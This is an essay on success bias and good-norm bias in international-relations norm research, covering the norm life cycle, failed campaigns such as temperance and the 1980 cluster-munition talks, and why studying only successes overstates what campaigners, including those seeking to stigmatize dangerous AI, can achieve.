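# Success bias in norm research: failed campaigns, harmful norms and what they imply for stigmatizing dangerous AI

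## What does norm research study, and what is it said to leave out?

Norm research, a branch of international relations, studies how shared ideas of right and wrong conduct arise, how they spread between countries, and whether they change how governments behave. Its best-known cases are the campaigns against slavery, for women's suffrage, and against chemical weapons and landmines. Critics within the field object that this sample is skewed because the campaigns succeeded and the scholars who studied them welcomed that success. People who hope to stigmatize the development of dangerous AI will look for precedents in the same cases and in the taboo against using nuclear weapons. If the sample is skewed, they can learn from it how such campaigns succeed, but not how often they do.

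### What a norm is

Scholars broadly agree that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, as Finnemore and Sikkink reported in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), an article that many later scholars build on or dispute. The actors here are mostly states, and the identity can be as broad as "state" or as narrow as "liberal state". A norm differs from other rules because it carries a sense of "ought". People think less of those who break it. They also think better of those who keep it, unless the norm is so settled that nobody notices compliance.

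Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they look for attempts to justify breaking it. In the 1990s, for example, the United States made a point of explaining why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink read this as a sign that a norm against landmines existed, because otherwise the United States would have had no need to explain itself. They distinguish the existence of a norm from obedience to it, which is sensible because otherwise the claim that norms change behaviour would be true by definition.

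The definition does not require a norm to be good. People who promote a norm always think it is good, as slaveholders thought slavery was. Many people who owned no slaves also thought slavery was appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it could not have existed without that belief.

Constructivism put norms at the centre of international relations. It explains what states do by shared ideas, identities and norms as well as by power and interest. Finnemore and Wendt (2024), in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New*, repeat its standard illustration that five North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than five hundred British ones, which the weapons alone cannot explain. The school took off in the 1990s, mostly among graduate students and untenured researchers, after the Cold War had ended in a way that the dominant theories had not allowed for. Non-governmental organisations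 were multiplying in the same years, and by Finnemore and Wendt's account, much of the best early constructivist work was about activists rather than states. By 2017, a quarter of the international relations scholars in a large survey called themselves constructivists.

### Dunant and the wounded

A norm entrepreneur is a person, organisation or state that works to persuade others to accept a new norm. The standard example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who came upon the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped the wounded. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) credits him with proposing, in an 1862 book, national societies to help armies' medical services and a treaty that would oblige armies to care for all wounded soldiers. A small committee in Geneva, the future ICRC, took up the proposals in February 1863. Delegates from sixteen states met in Geneva in August 1864 and signed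 the first Geneva Convention on the 22nd, according to the ICRC's *From the battle of Solferino*. The convention required armies to care for the wounded of either side and gave their medical services a common emblem, the red cross on white.

Dunant and his colleagues had to change the minds of commanders who regarded captured doctors and medical stores as spoils of war. After the treaty, the ICRC taught the new rules and collected and publicised reports of violations. Publicising violations is a form of stigmatization, which means marking a practice and those who engage in it as shameful, so that they lose standing.

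Even in the textbook case, the protection of the wounded, it is easy to give the norm entrepreneur too much credit. Finnemore and Sikkink trace that protection to the efforts of "one man", Henry Dunant. He supplied the ideas and the book, but it took a committee and a host government to turn them into law. *Birth of an idea* (2013), a history of the Red Cross's founding, records that the committee came together on Gustave Moynier's initiative and that the Swiss government invited the other governments to the treaty conference.

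### The life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink's main contribution was the norm life cycle, a model of how a norm gets from a few campaigners to general acceptance. Finnemore and Wendt recall that it grew out of a running argument between Finnemore and Sikkink. Finnemore had worked on large social structures and on what people take for granted, while Sikkink studied human rights activists and insisted that their inventiveness mattered. The model takes both views into account.

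During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a norm. They name a problem, sometimes one that nobody had regarded as a problem, and describe it in terms that fit what people already believe. They need an organisation to work from, either one built for the purpose, like the Red Cross, or an existing one, like the World Bank, whose other work then influences the norm. They may also have to behave badly by the standards of the day, as when suffragettes broke windows and refused to pay taxes. Finnemore and Sikkink find the entrepreneurs' motives hard to explain without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea.

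If enough states accept the norm, it cascades, meaning that governments adopt it faster and often without a domestic campaign. The norm now spreads through socialization, in which states that have accepted it, international organisations and activist networks praise states that join and censure those that do not, sometimes backing this with sanctions. Governments comply because they want to look legitimate, partly to their own citizens, because they want to belong, and because leaders want others to think well of them. Stigma should be most effective at this stage, since holdouts are more conspicuous.

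The last stage is internalization, when people stop arguing about the norm and take it for granted. Few people today, for example, debate whether women should vote. Habit and professional training, such as that of doctors or military lawyers, keep the norm in place.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggested that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. They acknowledged that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they would. Their best numbers come from women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote in the some eighty years between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early American meeting on women's rights, and 1930. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations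 at home, but some later ones acted without any such pressure.

Unless the counts are very rough, some of the later adopters were new states. Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930, which puts the total near sixty, but the twenty early adopters and forty-eight later ones add up to sixty-eight. New states adopted suffrage on a larger scale after 1950. The Pew Research Center found that 80% of the African countries it analysed introduced universal suffrage between 1950 and 1975, during decolonization, and that many newly independent countries did so along with their new constitutions.

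The norm still matters. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, the source of the suffrage figures, followed 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. They found that, over time, international links had more effect on whether countries adopted women's suffrage and national politics had less. They concluded that votes for women had become a taken-for-granted part of what a nation-state is. A founding assembly that copies the standard model is influenced by the norm, but it has not had to change its mind, so its vote is weak evidence of how much campaigners can sway a government that disagrees with them.

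The one-third rule also treats all states alike, though Finnemore and Sikkink knew that some matter more than others. They called a state critical if the norm's purpose is compromised without it. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines is not critical to a landmine ban. France and Britain made them, and their decisions to back the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade late that year. Moral standing can also give a state more influence than its arsenal would, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, since the landmine norm cascaded even though the United States refused. How far a norm can get without its critical states surely depends on the norm. A landmine ban protects people wherever states observe it, but some norms fail in their purpose if a single capable state stays out.

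### Two complaints that often pass for one

Critics accuse this literature of two biases. Success bias means drawing conclusions from norms that took hold while leaving out comparable ones that did not. Good-norm bias means choosing to study norms that scholars approve of, usually liberal or humanitarian ones. Either bias can occur without the other. A book about admirable campaigns that failed would have only good-norm bias, while a book about how racial segregation spread would have only success bias.

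People confuse the bias toward good norms with the bias toward successful ones because the favourite cases are both. The label "nice norm bias" is an example. Ryder McKeown used it in a 2009 article whose abstract the politics blog Duck of Minerva quoted in *Death to Norms* (2012). McKeown objected that scholars had neglected how the norm against torture, which they thought secure, could be reversed. That is mostly a complaint about outcomes, although the label sounds like a complaint about moral taste.

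The moral tilt is easy to see. When *Which norms matter?* (Legro 1997) summed up the promise of the new research, it listed norms that encourage free trade, protect the environment, enhance human rights and control heinous weapons. Finnemore and Wendt maintain that constructivism has no political programme, but they allow that the name appeals to people who believe institutions can change and who hope to leave the world a bit better. There is nothing wrong with that motive, but it affects which cases researchers study.

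Finnemore and Sikkink concede both points in principle in their 1998 article. They write that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point, and they compare the suffrage and anti-slavery campaigns with a temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, that did not reach one. They also name racial superiority, divine right and imperialism as norms that were once powerful. However, their two running illustrations are women's rights and the laws of war, which fall in the same part of the table below.

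| | Took hold | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved of by most scholars today** | Care for the wounded in war, from 1864 | A restriction on cluster munitions, in 1980 |
| **Harmful** | The acceptance of slavery, before abolition | The divine right of kings, once powerful and later lost |

The table includes dates because norms can move between columns. Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, escaped restriction in 1980, but a treaty banned them in 2008. Slavery was a very well-established norm for centuries. A better entry for the bottom right-hand cell would be a harmful rule that someone proposed to the world's governments and they rejected outright. There must have been many such proposals, but they are unappealing research topics because they failed and nobody regrets it.

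The two biases need different remedies. Adding failed humanitarian campaigns to the sample would help show how often good causes win, but not whether the methods of Dunant or the suffragists work as well for people with harmful aims. Studying how harmful norms spread would help answer that question, though it still would not give a success rate.

### Four ways to fail

"Failed norm" is itself a loose expression, because a proposed norm can come to grief at quite different points.

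A cause may never get on the agenda at all. Carpenter (2007), in *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, asked humanitarian practitioners about the stigma suffered by children born of wartime rape, a cause that had received little attention from advocates. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, reports that since the early 1990s campaigners have overlooked at least as many comparable weapons as they have got banned. Calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons began in 2004, but the advocacy community all but ignored them until Human Rights Watch, a large human rights organisation, took up the issue in 2012, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Researchers are also most likely to miss failures of this kind. If they detect norms by the arguments and excuses those norms provoke, a cause that nobody took up will have left them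 very little to find.

A proposal can also reach formal negotiations without states adopting it. Cluster munitions in 1980 are a clear example, because a similar proposal succeeded in the same negotiations. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, compares them with incendiary weapons such as napalm. Both were on the agenda when talks on inhumane weapons opened in 1978, both caused terrible injuries, and armies had used both on a massive scale in Vietnam. The resulting convention restricted incendiaries but not cluster munitions.

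A third possibility is that governments sign up to a norm and carry on as before. A familiar example is the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan and Germany were both parties, yet Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Historians and lawyers still argue over whether the pact did some good in the longer run. This kind of failure is typically hard to establish, because a count of signatures misses it and even a count of violations doesn't quite prove it, since there might have been more violations without the rule.

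Finally, states may adopt a norm, follow it fairly well, and later abandon it. McKeown's *Norm regress* argues that this happened to the prohibition of torture in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The prohibition had been among the strongest international norms, and the US government, which weakened it, had been its most important proponent. McKeown blames key members of the Bush administration for deliberately revising the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms ends with internalization, so McKeown added a stage for this decline and called it norm regress.

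## Who made the criticism, and is it true?

Constructivists had heard a version of the complaint about "nice norm bias" since 1996, long before McKeown made it. The first critics were working on the project they criticised. Some later critics thought that researchers ignored resistance, others that they flattered the West. Each charge needs its own evidence, and for most of them the critics gave examples rather than counting cases.

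### The dissenting chapter

*The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein 1996) collects essays arguing that norms and identity matter even in military affairs. In the twelfth chapter, Paul Kowert and Jeffrey Legro criticised the rest of the book. Katzenstein kept the chapter, though he recalls in the preface that friendly colleagues quietly urged him to drop it, while the project's opponents uniformly praised it as the best in the book.

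Kowert and Legro objected that researchers favoured the norm that "worked". Legro repeated the objection a year later in *Which norms matter?*, which compares three wartime norms that fared differently. The critics' evidence was a list of seven works that showed the bias and two that did not. The list shows that the bias existed, but it is poor evidence of how common the bias was, because the critics chose the works themselves.

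Kowert and Legro also asked how anyone can judge the strength of a norm except by its results. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, for instance, had argued in the same volume that states used unconventional weapons less as the taboo against them grew stronger. Unless researchers measure a norm's strength separately from its results, they will see norms that states obey as strong and tend to overlook those that states ignore.

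Kowert and Legro also raised the moral question. Several contributors thought that norms spread through networks of officials and international organisations. Kowert and Legro wondered why these networks should carry humanitarian norms rather than norms of national self-help, when nationalism was rising in parts of the world. They also pointed to a norm that had failed without anyone attacking it. In their view, the ban on bombarding undefended towns in the Hague Regulations of 1907 lost force as countries mobilised whole populations for war.

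Checkel (1998), in *The Constructive Turn in International Relations Theory*, reviewed Katzenstein's collection together with books by Finnemore and Audie Klotz. He thought constructivists had shown that norms matter, but his main complaint was that their theory typically failed to explain where norms come from, how they change, or why the same norm affects one country more than another. Explaining why a norm took hold in one country and not in another requires studying both, so his complaint also implies that researchers should study failures, though it is not a charge of success bias. Checkel praised Klotz's cross-national study of the struggle against apartheid as a step in that direction, and his notes list six other works that each kept to a single country or issue.

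### Whose norms, and whose resistance

Amitav Acharya objected in 2004 to the assumption that universal norms prevail over local ones. His evidence, summarised in Bloomfield's *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015), came from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN governments accepted one imported norm, cooperative security, after adapting it so that they would stay at the centre of the region's new forums. They largely rejected another, "constructive intervention", under which members would have put more pressure on one another over human rights. It clashed with their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. Acharya therefore had an adoption and a rejection by the same group of governments, which is a much better basis for explaining success than adoptions alone. In 2011 he added a third case, collective defence, which failed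 to catch on in Southeast Asia during the Cold War.

Ayşe Zarakol argued in 2014 that norm researchers treat non-Western states as agents only when they misbehave. In her account, researchers credit whoever persuaded such a state when it adopts a norm, but blame the state itself when it refuses. If scholars do write this way, they will overrate persuasion even where a norm did spread, because the adopting government may have had its own reasons.

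Bloomfield's criticism was the most general. He argued that scholars had studied norm entrepreneurs closely but neglected their opponents, whom he called norm antipreneurs. They treated the targets of campaigns as passive, concentrated on causes Western liberals favored, and took progress for granted. They mostly studied resistance that had failed, so a reader would naturally conclude that resistance usually fails. Cases in which nothing changed got less attention.

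Bloomfield's main example was the "spiral model", which Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1999 to explain how repressive governments come to respect human rights. Governments in the model deny abuses, get caught in their own rhetoric, make concessions or crack down, but they never argue back on moral grounds, as real governments do, sometimes successfully. Bloomfield cites Payne's study of a largely unsuccessful campaign for global labour standards, whose opponents, mainly in developing countries, called it protectionism and an imposition by the rich North.

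Bloomfield found the case studies of the spiral model convincing, and allowed that the model might describe many or even most recent instances of norms spreading, given how dominant liberal states were. He objected to what the early research left out, not to its findings. He made the same objection to Antje Wiener's work on contested norms, though it had done much to correct the picture of targets as passive. In her account, the parties argue over a norm and end up with something new, but in some of the cases that interested Bloomfield they kept what they had before.

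Mende, Heller and Reichwein (2022), in *Transcending a Western Bias*, restate the moral charge in geographical terms. They object to a contrast between "good" Western norms and "bad" non-Western ones, which they trace to colonial images of civilised and uncivilised peoples. They also oppose reversing the contrast, because a government can excuse abuses by dismissing human rights as Western. Much of their evidence comes from studies of cases that don't fit the contrast, such as Western democracies that resisted supposedly universal rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The evidence that the contrast is false is clearer than the evidence of how many scholars hold it.

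### What the accused have said

Finnemore and Sikkink had conceded much of this criticism before most of it was written. Their 1998 article includes harmful norms and norms that never reached a tipping point, and they thank Legro, among others, for comments on drafts. But they say openly that they rely on induction from existing research, and they still derive their account of how norms emerge by asking what the successful creation of most new norms had in common. They found two common factors, norm entrepreneurs and organisations from which the entrepreneurs could work.

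The failed temperance campaign, which evidently had entrepreneurs too, appears eleven pages later. Finnemore and Sikkink use it to support Margaret Keck and Sikkink's idea that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality. They do not consider what the failure implies for their own account of how norms emerge. Kowert and Legro's criticism holds on this point, although Finnemore and Sikkink deserve credit for supplying the counterexample.

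Norm researchers had a respectable reason for starting with successes. In 1988 Robert Keohane, a leading figure in the dominant school, told the critics of rationalist theory that they had made telling points but had no coherent research programme. Finnemore and Wendt recall in *When “Old” Constructivism Was New* that constructivists then had to explain events that rival theories could not, or explain them better. Researchers who have to prove that norms can change what states do will look for a case in which one visibly did, and a single good case is enough. The same cases become misleading when readers use them to estimate how often norms succeed.

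The early work also covers a serious failure. Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the best-known book on activist networks, discusses the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but also an attempt to end female circumcision among the Kikuyu of colonial Kenya. Protestant missionaries led the attempt in the 1920s, with some support from British officials. In 1929 missions demanded that their Kikuyu members renounce the practice, and many left the churches instead. The Kikuyu Central Association, a political organisation already fighting the colonial government over land, defended the custom, which became a symbol of resistance to foreign rule.

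Keck and Sikkink compare this with the campaign against footbinding in China. Missionaries took part in both campaigns, and both were concerned with injury to girls, but nationalists opposed the first campaign and supported the one in China. Chinese reformers adopted the cause as a way of strengthening the nation, and footbinding declined quickly. The critics were asking for this kind of comparison, and it counts against any claim that the first generation studied only successes.

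Finnemore and Sikkink's article of the same year suggests a different lesson. They mention that opponents of female circumcision made little headway while they used that name, and gained support once they called it mutilation and campaigned against violence against women. In this account, better wording turned an early failure into a success. In the Kenyan episode, however, the main problem seems to have been that the campaigners were foreigners backed by a colonial power. A better name would probably not have helped them much.

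A defender of the early literature could also point out that most new norms displace old ones, so a history of abolition is a history of how the norm supporting slavery died. Charli Carpenter, whose research on neglected causes came up earlier, credited the political scientist Patrick Cottrell with a similar observation on the blog Duck of Minerva. Even so, she agreed with McKeown that constructivists had paid much less attention to the death of norms than to their creation, and admitted that she had hardly thought about it herself. Bloomfield's objection also applies here, because the defenders of the old order always lose in histories of abolition, so these histories can't show how often such defenders win.

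With Risse and Ropp, Sikkink later revised the spiral model in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), which asks why governments that have committed themselves to human rights often fail to comply. Her *Evidence for Hope* (2017) argues that Latin American countries helped to create human rights law, which directly answers people who call these norms Western. It also argues that human rights work has achieved more than pessimists think. That argument is harder to use against the charge of success bias, since human rights are among the causes that critics accuse scholars of favouring.

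Finnemore and Wendt decline to answer their critics in their 2024 essay, but they give a reason for constructivism's optimism about political change. If people constructed an unjust institution, they can take it apart, "if not right away, then eventually." This is the closest any of the criticised scholars come to explaining why their school might have favoured hopeful cases. But the same reasoning applies to institutions worth keeping. People also constructed the prohibition of torture, and McKeown's point was that they could dismantle it.

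### Nobody has counted

The obvious test would be to take a large number of norm studies and record how each norm fared and whether it was good. *Contributions and Blind Spots of Constructivist Norms Research in International Relations, 1980–2018* (Peez, 2022) comes closest. It uses a dataset of 7,795 articles from mainstream English-language journals to compare norm research with international relations as a whole. It compares what scholars studied, how they studied it, which regions they wrote about and where they worked.

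Peez found that norm researchers had helped bring gender and public health into the discipline but had paid relatively little attention to terrorism and public opinion. Their work had become more empirical over the years, but it was still much more qualitative than the rest of the field and much less likely to combine several methods. Norm researchers were less concentrated in the United States than other scholars of international relations. Even so, norm research in these journals seemed no closer to a "Global IR" in the regions it covered or its authors' affiliations.

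These numbers give the geographical criticism some support. They also somewhat weaken Mende and colleagues' claim that the field has begun to look beyond the West, although Peez's sample ends in 2018 and leaves out books and journals in other languages. The shortage of work on terrorism may also point to a neglect of harmful norms, because governments have promoted norms that restrict liberty as part of counterterrorism. But Peez's findings don't cover whether the norms took hold or were desirable.

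Nobody else appears to have coded norm studies by outcome or moral content. Critics have argued for success bias and good-norm bias from examples, so nobody knows how large either bias is. Outcomes should be easier to code than moral content, provided that the coders fix a date and define success. Moral content is harder because people disagree about which norms are good. An essay on the academic website E-IR criticizes an enduring bias toward "good" norms and gives human rights and opposition to whaling as examples, but many Norwegians and Japanese would dispute that opposition to whaling is good.

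Even a complete count of the literature would not show whether it favors successful norms, because there is no register of proposed norms to compare it with. If three-quarters of the norms that scholars have studied took hold, the sample is skewed toward success only if fewer than three-quarters of all proposed norms do. Still, if Finnemore and Sikkink are right that many norms never reach a tipping point, the cases on which they built their model give good reason to believe that it rests on an unusually successful set.

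The charge of good-norm bias seems to fit research on campaigners better than research on norms generally, though the evidence here is only one book. Going by their titles, just two of the nine empirical chapters in Katzenstein's collection are about humanitarian norms: Price and Tannenwald's on chemical and nuclear weapons, and Finnemore's on humanitarian intervention. Others deal with French military doctrine before the Second World War and strategy in Maoist China. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman wrote about the spread of conventional weapons, and argued that developing states may acquire advanced ones for status rather than for use in war, a norm few humanitarians would welcome.

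### The field since

Scholars have taken the criticism seriously. Mende and colleagues describe three changes. Researchers now treat norms as open to dispute and reversal, study governments and activists in the global South as makers of norms, and examine repressive norms that Western actors promote. On the last point, Mende and colleagues and the E-IR essay both cite Clifford Bob, whose 2012 book on the global right wing includes campaigners for the right to bear arms. The new interest in norm decay has also met with objections. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that claims of norm death are empirically wrong.

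The best guide to what norm researchers now consider important is *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, edited by Sassan Gholiagha, Phil Orchard and Antje Wiener and published by Oxford University Press in December 2025. Its fifty-five chapters include Zoltán Búzás's "Failed Norm Emergence and Change", which appears alongside chapters on rhetoric, activist networks and socialization. The next section has six chapters on the strength and erosion of norms. In one, Peez discusses how to measure erosion. In another, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) review explanations that include stigmatization, crisis, precedent and legalization, and call for research into the conditions under which a norm starts to gain or lose strength.

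The methods are changing more slowly. Anette Stimmer and Adam Bower, in *A Rhetorical Approach to Norm Change* (2025), still ask for more quantitative and mixed-method work and for attention to a wider range of actors, much as Peez had three years earlier. In *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research*, Dongwook Kim recommends event history analysis, partly because it can help researchers choose their case studies. This technique tracks when each country in a set adopts a norm, so countries that hold out stay in the data. But it does not correct for which norms researchers choose to study. The long comparison of countries that adopted women's suffrage, for example, still examines a norm that spread worldwide. Correcting success bias among norms would require similar studies of norms that did not, such as temperance.

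Harmful norms have gained less attention from researchers than failed ones. None of the handbook's fifty-five chapter titles mentions harmful or illiberal norms. The closest is Audie Klotz's "Race and Racism in Norms Research".

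## Why do studies of successes overstate what campaigners can do?

Finnemore and Sikkink found norm entrepreneurs, such as Henry Dunant, behind most successful new norms, but such people may have been just as common behind the causes that failed. The finding therefore doesn't show that a cause with a norm entrepreneur has a good chance of succeeding. Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases because those cases had the result they want to explain. Legro made this kind of criticism when he charged that scholars favoured norms that "worked".

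### Half the information

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrated the mistake with seven imaginary developing countries, of which A and B grow fastest. A researcher studies only those two, finds that they share some factor X, and concludes that X caused their growth. The conclusion assumes that countries C to G have less of X, but the researcher has not checked. If they have just as much, X does not explain why A and B grow faster.

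Geddes then tested a real argument, that repressing labour helps developing countries grow. Scholars of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour during their years of fastest growth. This could plausibly have helped, for example by attracting foreign investors and keeping skilled labour cheap. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from one (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to four (banned unions or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, the more repressive countries did grow faster. But across the developing world, repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and slow-growing countries repressed workers as often as fast-growing ones.

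East Asia grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so specialists on East Asia were selecting successes even if they didn't choose their countries for their growth. A norm researcher who studied only treaties in force would unintentionally make the same mistake.

King, Keohane and Verba (1994) were blunter in *Designing Social Inquiry*, a textbook on research methods. They wrote that when every case has the same outcome, "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of that outcome without looking at cases that turned out differently. They advised researchers to "avoid them!", referring to such designs, but later in the book allowed that such a design might be a useful first step.

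Adding the missing cases does not always settle the matter, because the answer also seems to depend on which failures a researcher adds and how they are classified. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, doubted Geddes's result on labour. Three of the East Asian countries seemed to be missing from her comparison of the more advanced developing countries. They also thought that in Chile and Argentina, which she had counted as repressive and slow-growing, a powerful labour movement had contributed to a crisis that then led to both the repression and the slow growth. If the comparison were adjusted for both points, they thought, repression and growth would still go together. Geddes had not claimed to refute the argument, only to show that a more representative sample could change the answer.

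A single failure is even weaker evidence. Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolutions, drawn mainly from France, Russia and China, on nine Latin American countries. Some of them had the supposed causes but no revolution. Yet Sekhon noted in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that Geddes's data support the theory if the theory is only that the causes make revolution more likely. Similarly, the failed temperance campaign shows only that norm entrepreneurs don't guarantee success. Finding out whether they help requires comparing the success rates of campaigns with and without them.

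### The same fifty successes

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the chance that a proposed norm succeeds if it has a skilled entrepreneur:

P(success | entrepreneur) = P(entrepreneur | success) × P(success) / P(entrepreneur)

The vertical bar means "given". The term on the left is the share of proposals with skilled entrepreneurs that succeed, the figure a campaigner would like to know. P(entrepreneur | success) is the share of successful norms that had skilled entrepreneurs, and a researcher can calculate it from successes alone. P(success) is the share of all proposals that succeed, and P(entrepreneur) is the share of all proposals that have skilled entrepreneurs. To calculate either of these, a researcher needs to know something about the failures.

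Suppose people propose 1,000 norms, 50 succeed, and 40 of those 50 had skilled entrepreneurs. The table shows two worlds in which all of this is true.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with skilled entrepreneurs | 400 | 800 |
| Successes among them | 40 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| Proposals without skilled entrepreneurs | 600 | 200 |
| Successes among them | 10 (1.7%) | 10 (5%) |

In world A the formula gives 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.4, or 10%, so a proposal with a skilled entrepreneur is six times as likely to succeed as one without. In world B it gives 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.8, or 5%, the same rate as for proposals without one, so entrepreneurs make no difference. A historian who studied only the fifty successes would find in both worlds that four-fifths had skilled entrepreneurs. That figure would hold even if skilled entrepreneurs made success less likely. If 950 of the 1,000 proposals had them,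 only 4% of those would succeed, compared with 20% of the other fifty.

A researcher can test whether skilled entrepreneurs matter without knowing the overall success rate, by comparing the share of successes that had them with the share of all proposals that did. Those shares are 80% and 40% in world A, and both are 80% in world B. A random sample of fifty failures would be enough to tell the two worlds apart, since about nineteen would have had skilled entrepreneurs in world A and about forty in world B. People hoping to stigmatize dangerous AI also need the overall success rate, because they want to know the odds for a new campaign.

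Even the figures for world A would not prove that entrepreneurs cause success, because skilled campaigners may well choose causes that look winnable. Researchers may also call campaigners skilled because their campaigns succeeded, in which case skill would correlate with success even if it had no effect.

The arithmetic does not make world B more likely than world A. Studies of successes lead people to overstate what campaigners can do because, as Geddes observed, analysts tend to assume, without checking rigorously, that the cases they have not examined lack the supposed cause. Here, that means assuming that norms that never took hold had no campaigner like Dunant, which is easy to believe because hardly anyone writes biographies of the people who campaigned for them.

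Campaigners and experts take part in almost any negotiation over landmines, nuclear proliferation or the environment, as the political scientist Daniel Nexon pointed out in Duck of Minerva's *Norm's my uncle* (2005). It is easy to mistake their involvement for determining the result. Campaigners who tell researchers that they had a great deal of influence may be sincere, but they also have careers to justify.

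### What successes can teach

King, Keohane and Verba went too far, though, when they wrote that cases with a single outcome teach nothing about causes. Such cases can refute the claim that something is necessary for success. If skilled entrepreneurs were necessary, every successful norm would have had one. In both worlds of the example, ten successful norms had none, so skilled entrepreneurs cannot be necessary. Failed norms cannot refute such a claim, because a failure is compatible with any claim about what success requires. Douglas Dion defended single-outcome studies on this basis in a 1998 article.

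Confirming that a factor is necessary for success is harder than refuting it. The strength of the evidence depends on how common the factor is among all proposals, which a study of successes does not measure. If a factor made no difference and half of all proposals had it, five successes picked at random would all have it about 3% of the time, so finding it in all five would be good evidence that it matters. If 95% of proposals had it, all five would have it 77% of the time by chance. Some factors are also necessary only by definition. Every proposed norm has somebody who proposed it, so if that person counts as a norm entrepreneur, the presence of one does not help explain why a norm succeeded.

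Collier and Mahoney also defend studies of a single outcome because such studies can eliminate explanations, turn up new ones, and support reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. When researchers know little about an outcome, they may learn more from one or two cases they understand well than from a broad comparison in which they misjudge what to measure. Early norm researchers were arguably in that position. Collier and Mahoney still think researchers lose a great deal by leaving out contrasting cases, and they recommend including at least a secondary comparison.

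In *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023), the sociologist Charles Ragin defends studying only cases with the same outcome, which textbooks advise against. Ragin argues that explaining how something happens is different from explaining why it happens in some places and not in others, and gives the example of Howard Becker's research on how people become marijuana users. A survey might have shown that musicians were more likely to use the drug, but Becker had to study users to find out how they learned to use it. Likewise, someone who wants to know how campaigners got from a pamphlet to a treaty can learn most from campaigns that got a treaty. But Ragin calls the method primarily descriptive, and it is not meant to estimate how much difference campaigners make.

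Process tracing is the usual way to study a mechanism in one case. The researcher breaks the case into steps and looks for evidence that each step led to the next. Suppose a minister opposed a treaty, met a group of landmine survivors, and wrote in her private diary that evening that the meeting had changed her mind. If her government then signed, the diary is good evidence that campaigners influenced that decision, however many campaigns failed elsewhere. The strength of this evidence depends on how often ministers write such things when they have other reasons for changing course, and we can't learn that from the diary. *Justifying Models*, a chapter of an online book on causal inference, argues more generally that observational data alone cannot justify inferences from process tracing, even when the causes are simple.

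Process tracing does not remove selection bias either. Collier and Mahoney explain that cases with extreme outcomes tend to be ones in which several unusual factors coincided. Close study of these cases is valuable because it uncovers those factors, but it doesn't make the cases typical. Researchers go wrong when they apply an explanation drawn from these cases to all others. The minister's diary shows that survivors can change a minister's mind, but it doesn't show how many other ministers met survivors and still voted as they had always intended.

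### Which failures belong in the comparison

Countless norms never took hold, and most of them are absurd, so a study of failed norms needs a rule for choosing which to include. Mahoney and Goertz (2004) argue in *The Possibility Principle* that researchers studying cases in which something did not happen should include only those in which it could have. By their reasoning, the United States in 1900 teaches little about the causes of social revolution, because a revolution there was not a real possibility. They count a case as relevant if at least one of the causes in the theory was present, unless the case also had a feature already known to rule the outcome out.

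By this standard, the failed 1980 attempt to restrict cluster munitions is a good negative case, because states later banned them. A proposal that every country disband its army by next year would not qualify.

The choice of which proposals to count can decide the result. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 proposals in world A never had any chance, and that skilled entrepreneurs recognized this and avoided all of them. Without those 500, skilled entrepreneurs still succeed with 40 of 400 proposals, or 10%, and the others succeed with 10 of the remaining 100, also 10%. Skilled entrepreneurs appeared to do better only because the hopeless proposals were counted among everyone else's failures. Excluding those proposals also doubles the overall success rate, from 5% to 10%.

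The opposite mistake is to decide that a cause was hopeless because it failed. The abolition of the slave trade would have looked like a poor prospect for most of history, and a researcher who discarded every cause that looked that way would again be selecting on the outcome. A safer criterion is one that people could have applied when the proposal was made, such as whether at least one government had sponsored it. But that test leaves out campaigns that never found a sponsor, and finding one is part of a norm entrepreneur's job. Probably no criterion avoids both problems, so a careful study would report its results under more than one.

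### Norms that nobody mentions

Researchers also miss some of the greatest successes, because people no longer argue about a fully internalized norm or make excuses for breaking it. European dynasties once acquired provinces through marriage. No government tries that today or has to explain why it doesn't, so the rule against it rarely appears in lists of norms that changed the world.

Geddes described a similar problem in the study of war. If every state that failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century lost its independence, every state left in the eighteenth century would have the innovation. A random sample of those states would contain no evidence that the innovation had ever mattered. A norm that every state follows is equally hard to study, because there are no states without it to compare them with.

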